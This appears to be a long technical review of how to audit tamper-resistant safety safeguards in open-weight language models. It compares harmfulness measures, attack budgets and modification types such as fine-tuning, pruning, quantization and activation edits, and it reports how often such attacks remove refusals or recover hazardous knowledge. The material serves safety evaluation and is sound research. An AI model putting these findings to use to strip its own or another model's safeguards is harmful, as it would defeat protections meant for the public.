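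The example also shows a gap in the utility limit, which compares the attacked model with the same model just before the attack and so leaves out any damage the defence had already done. An attack on the TAR version can end with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.16 and still count as successful, while an attack on the undefended version has to keep the score at 0.41 or above. The 0.76 and the 0.88 in the table are therefore results for models that differ greatly in usefulness.

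Suppose the auditor instead counted only attacks that left the model scoring at least 0.40, whatever its starting score. The TAR model scores below 0.40 before any attack. Unless an attack restored its abilities, no configuration would count, and TAR would pass with no successful attacks recorded. Any other model with such badly damaged abilities would pass too, so this rule is worse than the one it replaces.

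I think an audit needs a separate limit for the developer. Let u_d be the utility of the defended model before any attack, u_n that of the same model without the defence, and ε the share of utility that a developer may reasonably give up. The defence should qualify for testing only if

u_d ≥ (1 − ε) u_n

TAR reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score by 60%, or by 47% under the more generous grading. It would fail this condition at any value of ε a developer could accept.

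TAR provided some protection. After malicious attacks, its model still refused 38% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Because refusals score zero, its average harmfulness was at most 0.62, well below the undefended model's 0.85. Many attacks left part of the refusal training in place, but the best attack still succeeded.

### When a broken model looks dangerous

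The simplest way to measure whether an attack has removed a safeguard is to search the model's answers for phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and count the answers without one. A badly damaged model doesn't produce those phrases, so this measure would score it as fully dangerous, even though it may only be repeating one word or giving irrelevant answers.

Researchers reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the model's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

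Their own measure takes the quality of the answer into account. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it.

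To check the measure, they had five people rate each of 1,361 answers from four models, including one stripped model. They took the median human rating as correct and compared several automatic measures with it. HarmBench, in the table, is a model that other researchers trained to classify answers as harmful or not. One version of StrongREJECT gives a general-purpose model a written rubric, and the other uses a small model trained to imitate the first.

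| Measure | Average overestimate | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| HarmBench | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

The rubric version has the smallest errors, and both versions are far better than searching for phrases. The last column matters most for an audit of tampering, because a model stripped of its safety fine-tuning answers nearly every harmful request, and even the best measure is off by about a fifth of the scale on answers that contain some harm. An untouched model is easier to score because it refuses most of these requests. Averaging over a few hundred answers cancels some of the error, but not any consistent bias.

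StrongREJECT also can't establish that an answer would work, because the judge rates how convincing the text is and doesn't test it. The requests are fairly easy. Souly and colleagues chose ones that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A high score therefore shows that a model is willing and coherent, but not that it could help with a weapon.

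Hossain and colleagues added the utility limit because an attack's highest harmfulness score can come from a model that few attackers would want. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

Two of the defences that the team built themselves show that the problem can persist under a relative limit. CTRL, which rewrites the safety training data, and T-Vaccine, which trains refusal while disturbing the model's internal activity, left the Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores between 0.07 and 0.09, slightly worse than guessing. Yet after malicious attacks the same models averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. They may still have been able to answer the easy questions in StrongREJECT, or the judge may have scored fluent text too highly, but the published figures don't settle which. CTRL itself may not have caused the damage, since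 ordinary fine-tuning on the same data damaged the model in much the same way.

Any limit on lost utility also rests on an assumption about what the attacker wants. Someone who wants abusive messages in bulk may not care about a 30% drop on an academic test. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers wouldn't need to stay within their limit, and report results with looser ones. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% increased the harmfulness scores, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen models.

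The MMLU-Pro score is a reasonable stand-in for many other abilities. It fell by at least 10% in 28 of 48 pairings of models and attacks. In 79% to 89% of those 28, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one of the two programming tests each fell by at least that much too. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical skills in biology research, were unrelated to MMLU-Pro scores, so an auditor worried about biological weapons would have to measure those skills directly.

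### How well the measures agree

An auditor's choice of harmfulness measure matters because the common measures don't rank attacked models in the same order. Hossain and colleagues compared how four of them changed under attack, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in exactly the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.71 with JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful tasks with its own grader, 0.66 with the requests from the safety gap toolkit, and 0.54 with the five-point scale from the 2023 fine-tuning experiments. The measures tend to agree, but models with close scores on one could easily rank in the opposite order on another.

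The two versions of StrongREJECT give different scores. After malicious attacks, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with the rubric and 0.76 with the small trained model. A pass mark of 0.80 would give opposite results, so an audit has to state which version its pass mark applies to. Zloczower and colleagues used the small trained model on a different set of requests, which is one reason not to compare their scores directly with those in *TamperBench*.

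Two studies from 2026 again compared automatic judges with human judgments, and their results seem at first to conflict. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two collections of answers labelled by people. The rubric version of StrongREJECT agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time on one collection and 93.0% on the other, second only to JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately. The 93.0% is less impressive than it sounds because only 73 of the 330 answers in that collection were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time.

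*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers ran jailbreak attacks on four models, collected answers that the small StrongREJECT model had scored above 0.5, and had people rate 6,642 of them. The raters judged only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. (The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round.) Four other automated judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

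Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers collected the answers. They kept only those that a judge had flagged, which leaves out all the refusals it had recognised correctly. One of their attacks generates up to 10,000 answers to a request and picks the one the judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms.

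An audit that takes one answer to each request largely avoids this problem. A search over 40 configurations still favours whatever the judge scores highly, but it selects on the average score over a whole set of requests, so a few mistakes have little effect. The search would give a misleading result only if the judge consistently scored some configuration's text too highly.

That could happen with damaged models, and neither study tested it, because both used prompts and left the weights alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that circuit breaking may confuse judges, since it makes a model produce garbled text in response to harmful requests. The obvious precaution is for people to read some of the answers behind each winning score. Hossain and colleagues did this with ten answers from each of eight models, before and after one attack. All ten from the attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct were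 direct and coherent, though a direct reply isn't always harmful.

Sampling error sets a floor under all these comparisons. StrongREJECT has 313 requests, and Souly and colleagues calculate that in the worst case this fixes a score to within

1.64 × √(0.25 / 313) ≈ 0.046

with 90% confidence. TAR's improvement of 0.12 is larger than that. CRL's improvement of 0.01 is too small to mean anything.

### Missing knowledge needs a different test

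Counting refusals gives the wrong result when the safeguard is pretraining data filtering. A model that never learned a subject may answer every question about it without refusing, but incorrectly. The lack of refusals would suggest that the safeguard had failed, although nobody had learned anything dangerous. StrongREJECT could also wrongly indicate failure if the invented answers sounded specific enough.

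A knowledge test has the opposite weakness. It can't detect the loss of refusal, as the nearly unchanged WMDP scores in the safety gap tests showed. An auditor therefore has to know which kind of safeguard they are testing before choosing a measure. *TamperBench* deals with refusal and leaves filtering mostly to later work.

An auditor can test for missing knowledge by asking the model questions with known answers. O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP biology questions, which cover six topics and offer four options each. A model can sometimes pick the right option from the way the options are written, without knowing the subject, so the team also prepared a subset of questions less open to such shortcuts and another in a fill-in-the-blank style.

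Multiple-choice tests have a useful floor, the score expected from random guessing. If a model scores far below it, lack of knowledge can't be the reason, and the auditor should check whether the model is answering in the required format.

### Scoring the whole course of training

*TamperBench* scores a model at the end of each attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) argue in *TamperTest* that this discards useful information. A model that stays safe for 400 training steps before failing has resisted far better than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

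Their test concerns hazardous knowledge. At step t of an attack lasting T steps, they define

- S(t), safety, as 1 minus the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions
- C(t), capability, as its average accuracy on three general tests

and combine them into a single number, the tamper resistance integral:

R = (1/T) ∫ S(t) C(t) dt, taken from 0 to T

(The published formula leaves out the 1/T, but the published scores are all below 1, which requires dividing by the length of the run.) Multiplying safety by capability at each step means that a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. Multiplying the two averages instead would let a model score well by being safe early in the attack and capable late.

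Suppose the product S × C is 0.5 while the safeguard holds and 0.1 after it fails, and the attack lasts 500 steps. A model whose safeguard fails at step 400 scores 0.42, and one whose safeguard fails at step 50 scores 0.14. A test at the end of the run would give both models 0.1 and would not show that one safeguard lasted longer.

However, the gap depends on when the auditor stops the attack. If the same attack runs for 5,000 steps, the two models score 0.132 and 0.104, which look nearly alike. Such a score means little without the length of the run.

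Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, measuring each every 100 steps for 500 steps. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Tamper resistance integral |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (highest of the eleven) | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR (lowest) | 0.145 |

The table gives no good reason to think that latent adversarial training helped. This defence disturbs a model's internal activity during training to teach it to behave safely anyway. It scored only 0.005 better than no defence, while changing how many examples the attack processed at each step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The comparison also uses two different models, a defended Llama 3 and an undefended Llama 3.1.

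TAR scored low even though its safety, averaged over the run, was 0.917. It therefore answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Its average capability of 0.144 is also lower than one would expect from guessing. The most likely explanation is that the model often failed to give an answer the grader could read, as it did on MMLU-Pro, and that the test counted those failures as safety. This made a broken model look safe, whereas a refusal test can make one look dangerous. Multiplying safety by capability kept TAR at the bottom of the ranking, as intended, but the safety figure alone would have been badly misleading.

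I think the deeper problem is that a model can score well on the integral without resisting tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed define tamper resistance as making removed knowledge hard to recover, but nobody had removed knowledge from most of their eleven models. A small model that never learned much biology gets a high S(t) at every step. A model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.4 also gets the same score as one with these figures reversed, although the second has little protection left. Dahlgren and Muhamed let users weight safety and capability differently, but then the ranking depends on the weights.

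Measuring throughout the run is still a good idea. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models didn't deteriorate steadily and sometimes recovered for a while, so the result of a single test depends on when it is run. An attacker can save copies at any point and keep the best one. Plotting harm and utility as separate curves, as Zloczower and colleagues do, shows when the first copy worth keeping appears, which an average over the run can't show.

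### Steps, tokens, computing and money

Auditors need a common unit of attacker effort to compare defences. Training steps are the most popular unit but probably the worst, because a step can process a handful of examples or hundreds.

Tokens are a better measure because they show how much text the model trained on. The filtered models' figures of 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens work out to about 30,000 tokens a step. But a token count also needs a definition. Zloczower and colleagues count only tokens in the answers the model is learning to give, and count them again each time training repeats an example. An attacker who trains three times on a small dataset therefore has the same count as one who trains once on a dataset three times the size, although the larger dataset may be much harder to obtain.

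Neither unit accounts for model size. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for counting arithmetic operations instead. It borrows the work factor from computer security, where engineers rate a system by how much computation an attacker needs to break it. The paper's experiments concern prompts, but the same measure applies to fine-tuning.

A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, so training on D tokens costs roughly

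2ND + 4ND = 6ND

operations. For the largest attack on the filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, this gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. The same attack on a model with 70 billion parameters would cost ten times as much, although the number of steps and tokens would be the same.

The formula also shows how much of the range of possible attacks an audit has covered. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained the *Deep Ignorance* models on 550 billion tokens, so their largest attack used about 1/1,800 of the pretraining compute. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded only attackers who could use a significant fraction of that compute. If a significant fraction means a tenth, the *Deep Ignorance* experiment did not test attacks between the size of its largest and about 180 times that size.

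Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to count operations rather than hours or dollars because the count doesn't depend on the hardware or how efficiently someone uses it. Anyone can convert the count to time or money later. For example, a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need just under nine hours for the attack on the filtered models, which would cost about 26 dollars at three dollars an hour.

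A sum that small suggests that attackers are often not limited by compute, and a count of operations leaves out training data and skill. A monetary estimate can include all of these, but prices change, and estimating what an expert's time would cost a criminal is mostly guesswork. The most useful report would list the tokens, the operations and the source of the data separately, along with a price and its date.

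The attack budget should also include the runs spent searching for a configuration that works. If only one configuration in 40 works, finding it may take 40 runs. Once somebody publishes it, everyone else needs only one. An auditor could report both figures, to show how much compute the attack takes for someone working alone and for someone using the published method.

Tampering also differs from the prompt attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues studied because it takes effort only once, rather than for each harmful request. After the fine-tuning, getting a harmful answer is as easy as getting an ordinary one, both for the attacker and for anyone who downloads the copy. Auditors should therefore compare the cost of removing a safeguard with the value of everything the modified model will do for all its users, which makes even several thousand dollars look low.

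## Which kinds of modification an audit should cover

Most tests of durability involve fine-tuning the model. In *TamperBench*, for example, eight of the nine attacks are forms of fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the model can also modify it in other ways, and researchers disagree about whether surviving fine-tuning is evidence that a safeguard will survive those too.

A model that resists fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to other kinds of modification. The argument that it should resist them is that fine-tuning can move every weight in any direction, so it is the most powerful change available, and a model that withstands it should withstand weaker ones. But a training run reaches new weights by following the gradient one step at a time, and a defence can obstruct that path without making the weights at the end of it any less dangerous. A change that reaches those weights another way,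 or that doesn't alter the weights, may not be obstructed.

### The other changes

- **Weight editing** changes selected weights directly, using a calculation instead of a training run.
- **Pruning** sets the weights that seem to matter least to zero, usually to make a model smaller or faster.
- **Quantization** stores each weight with less precision so that the model needs less memory.
- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them.
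- **Distillation** trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs. The first model's weights stay as they were.
- **Changes to internal activity** leave the stored weights alone and alter the numbers the model computes while it runs.

Casper and colleagues list all of these among the changes that can impair a model's safety, along with methods for inserting backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). They write that apart from fine-tuning, nobody has yet studied these threats adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. That was slightly too strong even then, since an earlier paper that Casper co-wrote had altered the internal activity of models protected with RepNoise and TAR. The published tests now look like this:

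| Change | Tests against safeguards meant to resist tampering |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Many |
| Changes to internal activity | Several |
| Weight editing | A few defences, in 2026 |
| Pruning | Yes, but with a general compression method not aimed at the safeguard |
| Quantization | Mainly ordinary unlearning |
| Merging, distillation | None that Casper and colleagues knew of |

Distillation is unusual because it produces a different model. A defence that makes one set of weights hard to retrain does not directly protect another set, so any protection depends on whether the first model's answers pass on its refusals or its gaps in knowledge. The fine-tuning results provide very little evidence about that.

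### Tampering as a test of unseen prompts

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of different kinds of modification. It examines how well safeguards withstand tampering and whether evaluators can use tampering to detect risks from harmful prompts that nobody has tried yet. The second question matters for closed models too.

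They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. Eight versions from each method, plus a public release of TAR, made 65 models. They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks used only prompts, two altered internal activity, one pruned the model and three fine-tuned it, including one that used harmless text. These are the scores on the WMDP biology questions for the best version from some of the methods:

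| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

An evaluator who tested only with prompts would have thought circuit breaking almost perfect. TAR held up best against tampering, but the model could barely produce fluent text, judging by its conversation score.

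Che and colleagues analysed which models each of 11 attacks succeeded against. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, so the attacks were related. The most important pattern separated the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from the rest. Prompt attacks closely resembled one another, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, while the tampering attacks were less closely related to prompt attacks and to each other. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning behaved much like the simpler prompt attacks. A model's rank under harmful fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to its rank under other changes.

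The size of the effect was more informative than the ranking. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the stronger of the two harmful fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. It also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team couldn't see.

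Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were better predictors of which models would be more vulnerable to prompts, though the correlations were weaker for the institute's attack. In a statistical model with four predictors, adding tampering results to prompt results raised the correlation with the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest improvement. Predictions across subjects were worse. When the team switched to a different set of biology questions from the institute, most tampering results added little predictive value beyond the model's ordinary WMDP score.

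### What "upper bound" can mean here

It is tempting to call the fine-tuning result an upper bound on what prompts can achieve. Che and colleagues use the more careful phrase "conservative estimates". Let f(M) be the harm measured after fine-tuning model M, and p(M) the worst harm that any prompt could get from it. A true upper bound would require

f(M) ≥ p(M) for every model M

including the effect of prompts that nobody has written. Nobody can measure p(M), only the best prompt found so far, which may be well below it. The institute's attack had already beaten fine-tuning on five models. The 65 models were also not 65 independent trials, because they all came from one base model and most were successive versions from the same eight training runs.

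Even if the inequality held, it would cover only prompts. For tampering, f(M) is a lower bound on the worst-case damage, because another fine-tuning run or another kind of change might do more. An auditor could properly use the same number as a cautious estimate of the threat from prompts and an optimistic estimate of the threat from tampering, but the report has to make clear which is which.

The experiment also gives little support for inferring general durability from a passed fine-tuning test, because it contained no good example of a model that resists fine-tuning and still works. Nearly all the models failed the fine-tuning attacks badly, so it isn't surprising that prompts rarely did worse damage. Che and colleagues also attacked nine versions of the same Llama model, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do more damage than prompts, but nine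 models were too few to show whether a model's resistance to one predicted its resistance to the other.

### Tampering without training

Later studies looked directly at safeguards that people had built to survive fine-tuning or had put in during pretraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, covers three models:

- Qwen3.5-9B
- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining
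- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destruct defence

The study used two kinds of tampering that involve no training. One uses only the text given to the model, and the other alters the internal activity behind refusals. The study reports substantially higher rates of harmful responses and concludes that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning remain brittle under these changes, which need fewer resources. Because the three models differ in family and size as well as in safeguard, the design is better suited to testing whether each can fail than to finding which safeguard is best.

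Comparing safeguards requires models that are otherwise alike. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, used six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had varied the safety measures in its training data. These measures included removing unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational ones, tagging harmful material and adding examples of refusals. The team gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after changing its internal activity.

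The version with filtering and rewriting alone refused the largest number of harmful requests before modification, but lost many of those refusals afterward. The version with all four measures lost the fewest. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety is harder to remove when it depends on several signals spread through the model, and that training for refusal alone is the most fragile.

The first conclusion fits the results. The second is less well supported, because none of the six versions had refusal training alone. The team also applied the change with the same settings throughout and did not search for the most damaging version. Qwen3, one of the ordinary comparison models, lost no refusals at all. It may be unusually durable, but it is equally possible that this version of the change missed its target. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found brittleness in a safety-pretrained model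 of the same size, so the best version's apparent resistance needs a harder test.

### A defence against the other changes

Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) that defences built against fine-tuning can fail under other simple changes. They also proposed a defence, ART, which a developer can use alone or on top of an existing one.

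ART is a look-ahead defence like TAR, but it rehearses an edit to the model instead of a fine-tuning run. At each training step the developer makes an edited copy with weights θ̃, then adjusts the original weights θ to reduce

−γ₁ log L_h(θ̃) + γ₂ L_keep(θ)

L_h is again the loss on harmful answers, so the first term makes the edited copy worse at producing them. L_keep preserves the answers the developer wants from the unedited model, and the two γ's set the balance between the terms. As in TAR, the developer computes the update that would improve the edited copy and applies it to the unedited model.

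Kuo and colleagues tested the result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded:

| Defence | After fine-tuning | After the kind of edit ART rehearses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

This is probably the most direct evidence on whether resistance to one kind of change carries over to another. TAR's resistance carried over to some extent, lowering the second column by 16 points, but ART's didn't carry over to fine-tuning at all. Using both gave the best result against fine-tuning and nearly the best against the edit, but two-thirds of the edited model's answers were still harmful.

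The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. In another experiment in the same paper, with the same base model and benchmark, the edit succeeded against TAR on only 26% of requests, compared with 83% here. When Kuo and colleagues applied ART to a small Gemma model with ordinary safety training, attack success fell from 93% to 49%, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%.

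Some researchers argue that suppressing refusals will keep working as long as the harmful knowledge remains in the model. If so, filtering that knowledge out of the pretraining data should have an advantage against this kind of modification.

### Changes made to save memory or time

Many people quantize or prune a model only to run it on cheaper hardware, and they may never check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantization undid unlearning. An audit that covers only deliberate attacks would miss safety losses caused by compression, even though most people may use compressed copies.

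New efficiency measures keep adding to the modifications an audit should cover. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. An operator can reduce computation by using even fewer. *SafeStart* (2026) examines how this affects safety, and its method would suit other small changes.

Both the original and the altered model answer the same 472 harmful requests. Let b be the number of answers that turn from safe to harmful and c the number that turn from harmful to safe. The net change is

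(b − c) / 472

and if the alteration had no real effect, a flip in either direction would be equally likely. Suppose 20 answers become harmful and 5 become safe. The net change is 3.2 percentage points, and so uneven a split would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. With 60 and 45 flips the net change would be the same, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time. An auditor who reported only the two overall rates would lose this distinction.

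An audit should also rerun the unaltered model, because arithmetic on graphics processors isn't exactly repeatable. When *SafeStart* reran seven original models with the requests in a different order, the harmful rate shifted by up to 2.75 points. A two-point shift after quantization would therefore mean very little on such a test.

Modifications do not always weaken safety. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers pruned models to make them less harmful. Pruning raised the refusal rate under a prompt attack from 35% to about 60% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 40% to over 80% for a Mistral model. When the researchers then disabled refusal, the Llama model remained less harmful, but the Mistral model did not. An audit that reports testing a model against pruning should therefore also state what the pruning was meant to do.

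### How much coverage an audit can afford

Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing "computationally prohibitive". Testing seven kinds of change with 40 configurations each would take 280 runs per model. Testing every ordered pair of different kinds would take 7 × 6 × 40² = 67,200 runs, and an attacker could combine more than two. Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet has a general understanding of which configurations an auditor needs and which are redundant.

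This is a good argument against promising complete coverage but a much weaker one for testing only fine-tuning, because the other tests can take little compute. Che and colleagues count the passes through the model that each attack needed to develop. Their heaviest prompt search took up to 25,600 forward passes, while pruning took 224 and each change to internal activity took 600 forward and 600 backward. They give 16 or fewer in each direction for fine-tuning, although their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps, which is still small. Most of the cost of a serious audit comes from searching over configurations and scoring the answers, so adding one or two runs of a neglected kind of modification would add little.

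Some of the money could come from fine-tuning tests that largely repeat one another. In *TamperBench*, the six malicious fine-tuning attacks had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84, whereas Hossain and colleagues included only one attack on internal activity. That attack was comparatively mild on the models with seven or eight billion parameters, but other changes of the same kind might do more damage. An auditor can judge such trade-offs by what a smaller set of tests would miss. If A is the full set of attacks tried in earlier audits and S a cheaper selection from it, the shortfall for a given model is

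max m(a) over A − max m(a) over S

where m(a) is the harm measured after attack a. A good selection keeps this small across many models, particularly those with unfamiliar safeguards. It can't reveal the shortfall from attacks that nobody has tried.

One modification that defeats the safeguard within the budget refutes a general claim of durability, so the auditor can start with the tests that need the fewest resources and stop at the first clear failure. Only safeguards that survive these tests need the more intensive searches, and so far few have. An auditor who also wants to tell users which ordinary changes are safe can't stop early, because that requires a result for each change.

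*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that scans a model's internal activity for the separation between harmful and harmless content that safety training creates. Some modifications collapse or rotate this separation, but others leave it intact, and the tool classified 10 of 14 model configurations correctly. It could help flag suspicious copies after release, but it can't replace attacking the model, because it detects changes already made and doesn't measure how much change the safeguard would survive.

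*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing at the level of prompts, internal activity and weights before release. A reasonable minimum would be a thorough fine-tuning search, a smaller search over changes to internal activity, at least one direct weight edit, and a check of the compressed versions people are likely to run. The audit should list merging and distillation as untested until someone develops good tests for them.

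## Whether durability claims in model documentation can be proved wrong

Some durability claims are too vague for any result to contradict, however many kinds of modification an auditor tests. One example is "This model has robust, tamper-resistant safeguards." If a tester gets harmful answers from the model after an afternoon of fine-tuning, the developer can reply that nobody promised resistance to that much training, that the answers weren't harmful enough to matter, or that the attack had ruined the model anyway. Any of these replies may be fair, and the wording of the claim rules out none of them.

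### Filling in the terms

The developer has to settle these disputes in advance to make the claim testable. The example below uses illustrative numbers to show one way to do this for an invented model with a safeguard against hazardous biology.

| Term | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Model version | One weights file, identified by its checksum |
| Threat model | Someone who has the file and fine-tunes it with any settings, any random seed and any data except the test questions |
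| Attack budget | Up to 10 million training tokens in a run, and up to 40 runs |
| Measure | Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions |
| Failure threshold | More than 40% correct |
| Permitted loss of utility | The attacked model must keep 90% of its MMLU-Pro score, and the safeguard itself may cost at most 5% |

(A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes.)

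The vague claim then becomes: "No fine-tuning run within this budget will produce a model that answers more than 40% of the questions correctly and keeps 90% of its general ability." A tester who reaches 55% after 8 million tokens, with the model's general ability intact, has proved the developer wrong. Reaching 55% with 20 million tokens or by editing the weights directly falls outside the claim. Both results are still worth publishing, because users care about more than the developer chose to promise.

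A precise claim can also be worthless. A developer could truthfully promise that a safeguard will survive ten training steps, or set the threshold for failure so high that no attack would reach it. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Outsiders can check whether a precise claim is true, but they still have to judge whether its attack budget is realistic.

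### One success against many failures

The invented claim covers every attack within the budget, so a single successful attack refutes it. The tester must show that the attack stayed within the stated terms and that the result is clear of measurement noise. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a single result of 41% is too close to 40% to refute the claim. A result of 55% would be enough, provided other people can reproduce it from the tester's records.

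Failed attacks can't prove the claim in the same way. Suppose a tester draws n attacks at random from some large pool and all of them fail. Let p be the share of attacks in the pool that would succeed. The chance of seeing n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the largest p that leaves this chance at 5% or more is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 26 failed attacks, the chance that any one attack succeeds could still be about 11%. After 300 it could still be 1%, and an attacker who keeps trying needs only one success. Even this calculation overstates the safeguard's durability, because it assumes that attackers draw from the tester's pool of attacks, which may not include a new kind of attack.

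One successful attack doesn't refute a durability claim that isn't about every attack. Tamirisa and colleagues, who invented TAR, define a safeguard as tamper-resistant if its safety score stays high across "a broad range" of strong attacks. This definition allows a few failures but doesn't specify how many. With 40% as the highest acceptable score, TAR's biosecurity model withstood 18 of the 26 attacks they tried. It is therefore false that TAR withstands all of these attacks and true that it withstands about two-thirds of them, but whether that counts as "a broad range" is a matter of judgment. Each score is an average of three runs, so the worst individual runs may have scored higher.

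The difference between "every" and "some" also explains two findings about TAR that look contradictory. Tamirisa and colleagues wanted to know whether people could still fine-tune a protected model for harmless purposes, so they trained two of their models on economics text:

| Model | Economics score | Score on the hazardous subject |
|---|---|---|
| Protected for biosecurity | 59.7% → 64.7% | 28.1% → 30.1% |
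| Protected for chemical security | 58.6% → 62.8% | 28.4% → 27.5% |

The TAR models learned economics and their safeguards held. TAR's developers concluded that strong tamper resistance *can* be compatible with harmless fine-tuning, and one good example is enough to establish that. That example doesn't show that harmless fine-tuning never undoes the safeguard, and the independent re-test of TAR found harmless data that brought back much of the hazardous knowledge. Both findings can be right, but a model card that turned the economics result into "users can safely fine-tune this model" would be wrong.

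### From thousands of steps to hundreds

TAR's own headline claim has changed. An early version of the paper's abstract held that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. The current version has "hundreds of steps". The order of events is as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The paper first appears as a preprint |
| 7 August 2024 | The inventors release their code and models |
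| 14 October 2024 | They announce a fault in their training data and a replacement model |
| December 2024 | The independent re-test appears |
| 10 February 2025 | They post the revised paper, with "hundreds of steps" |
| 2025 | The conference version appears with the same wording |

In October, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in the project's code repository, *tamper-resistance*, that they had found contamination in one of their datasets and had trained a new biosecurity model, TAR-Bio-v2, which they asked people to use for evaluations.

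According to an appendix to the conference paper, the ordinary conversations meant to preserve the model's general abilities included a significant amount of material on the hazardous subject, so one part of the training taught what the other was meant to suppress. This was why questions in a chat format had drawn out so much of the knowledge. The inventors cleaned the data and retrained with the same settings, which fixed that weakness.

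The appendix also describes a fault in the inventors' durability tests. A widely used software library had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one, so every shuffling order in the test attacks had already been used to train the defence. After correcting the fault, the inventors repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. The safeguard held steadily for about 500 steps in every run, after which the runs began to diverge.

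The appendix doesn't mention the abstract, so the link between this result and the new wording is an inference. It is fairly safe because the runs matched for hundreds of steps but not for thousands, and the revised paper uses 500 steps as its example of a reasonable limit on the attacker.

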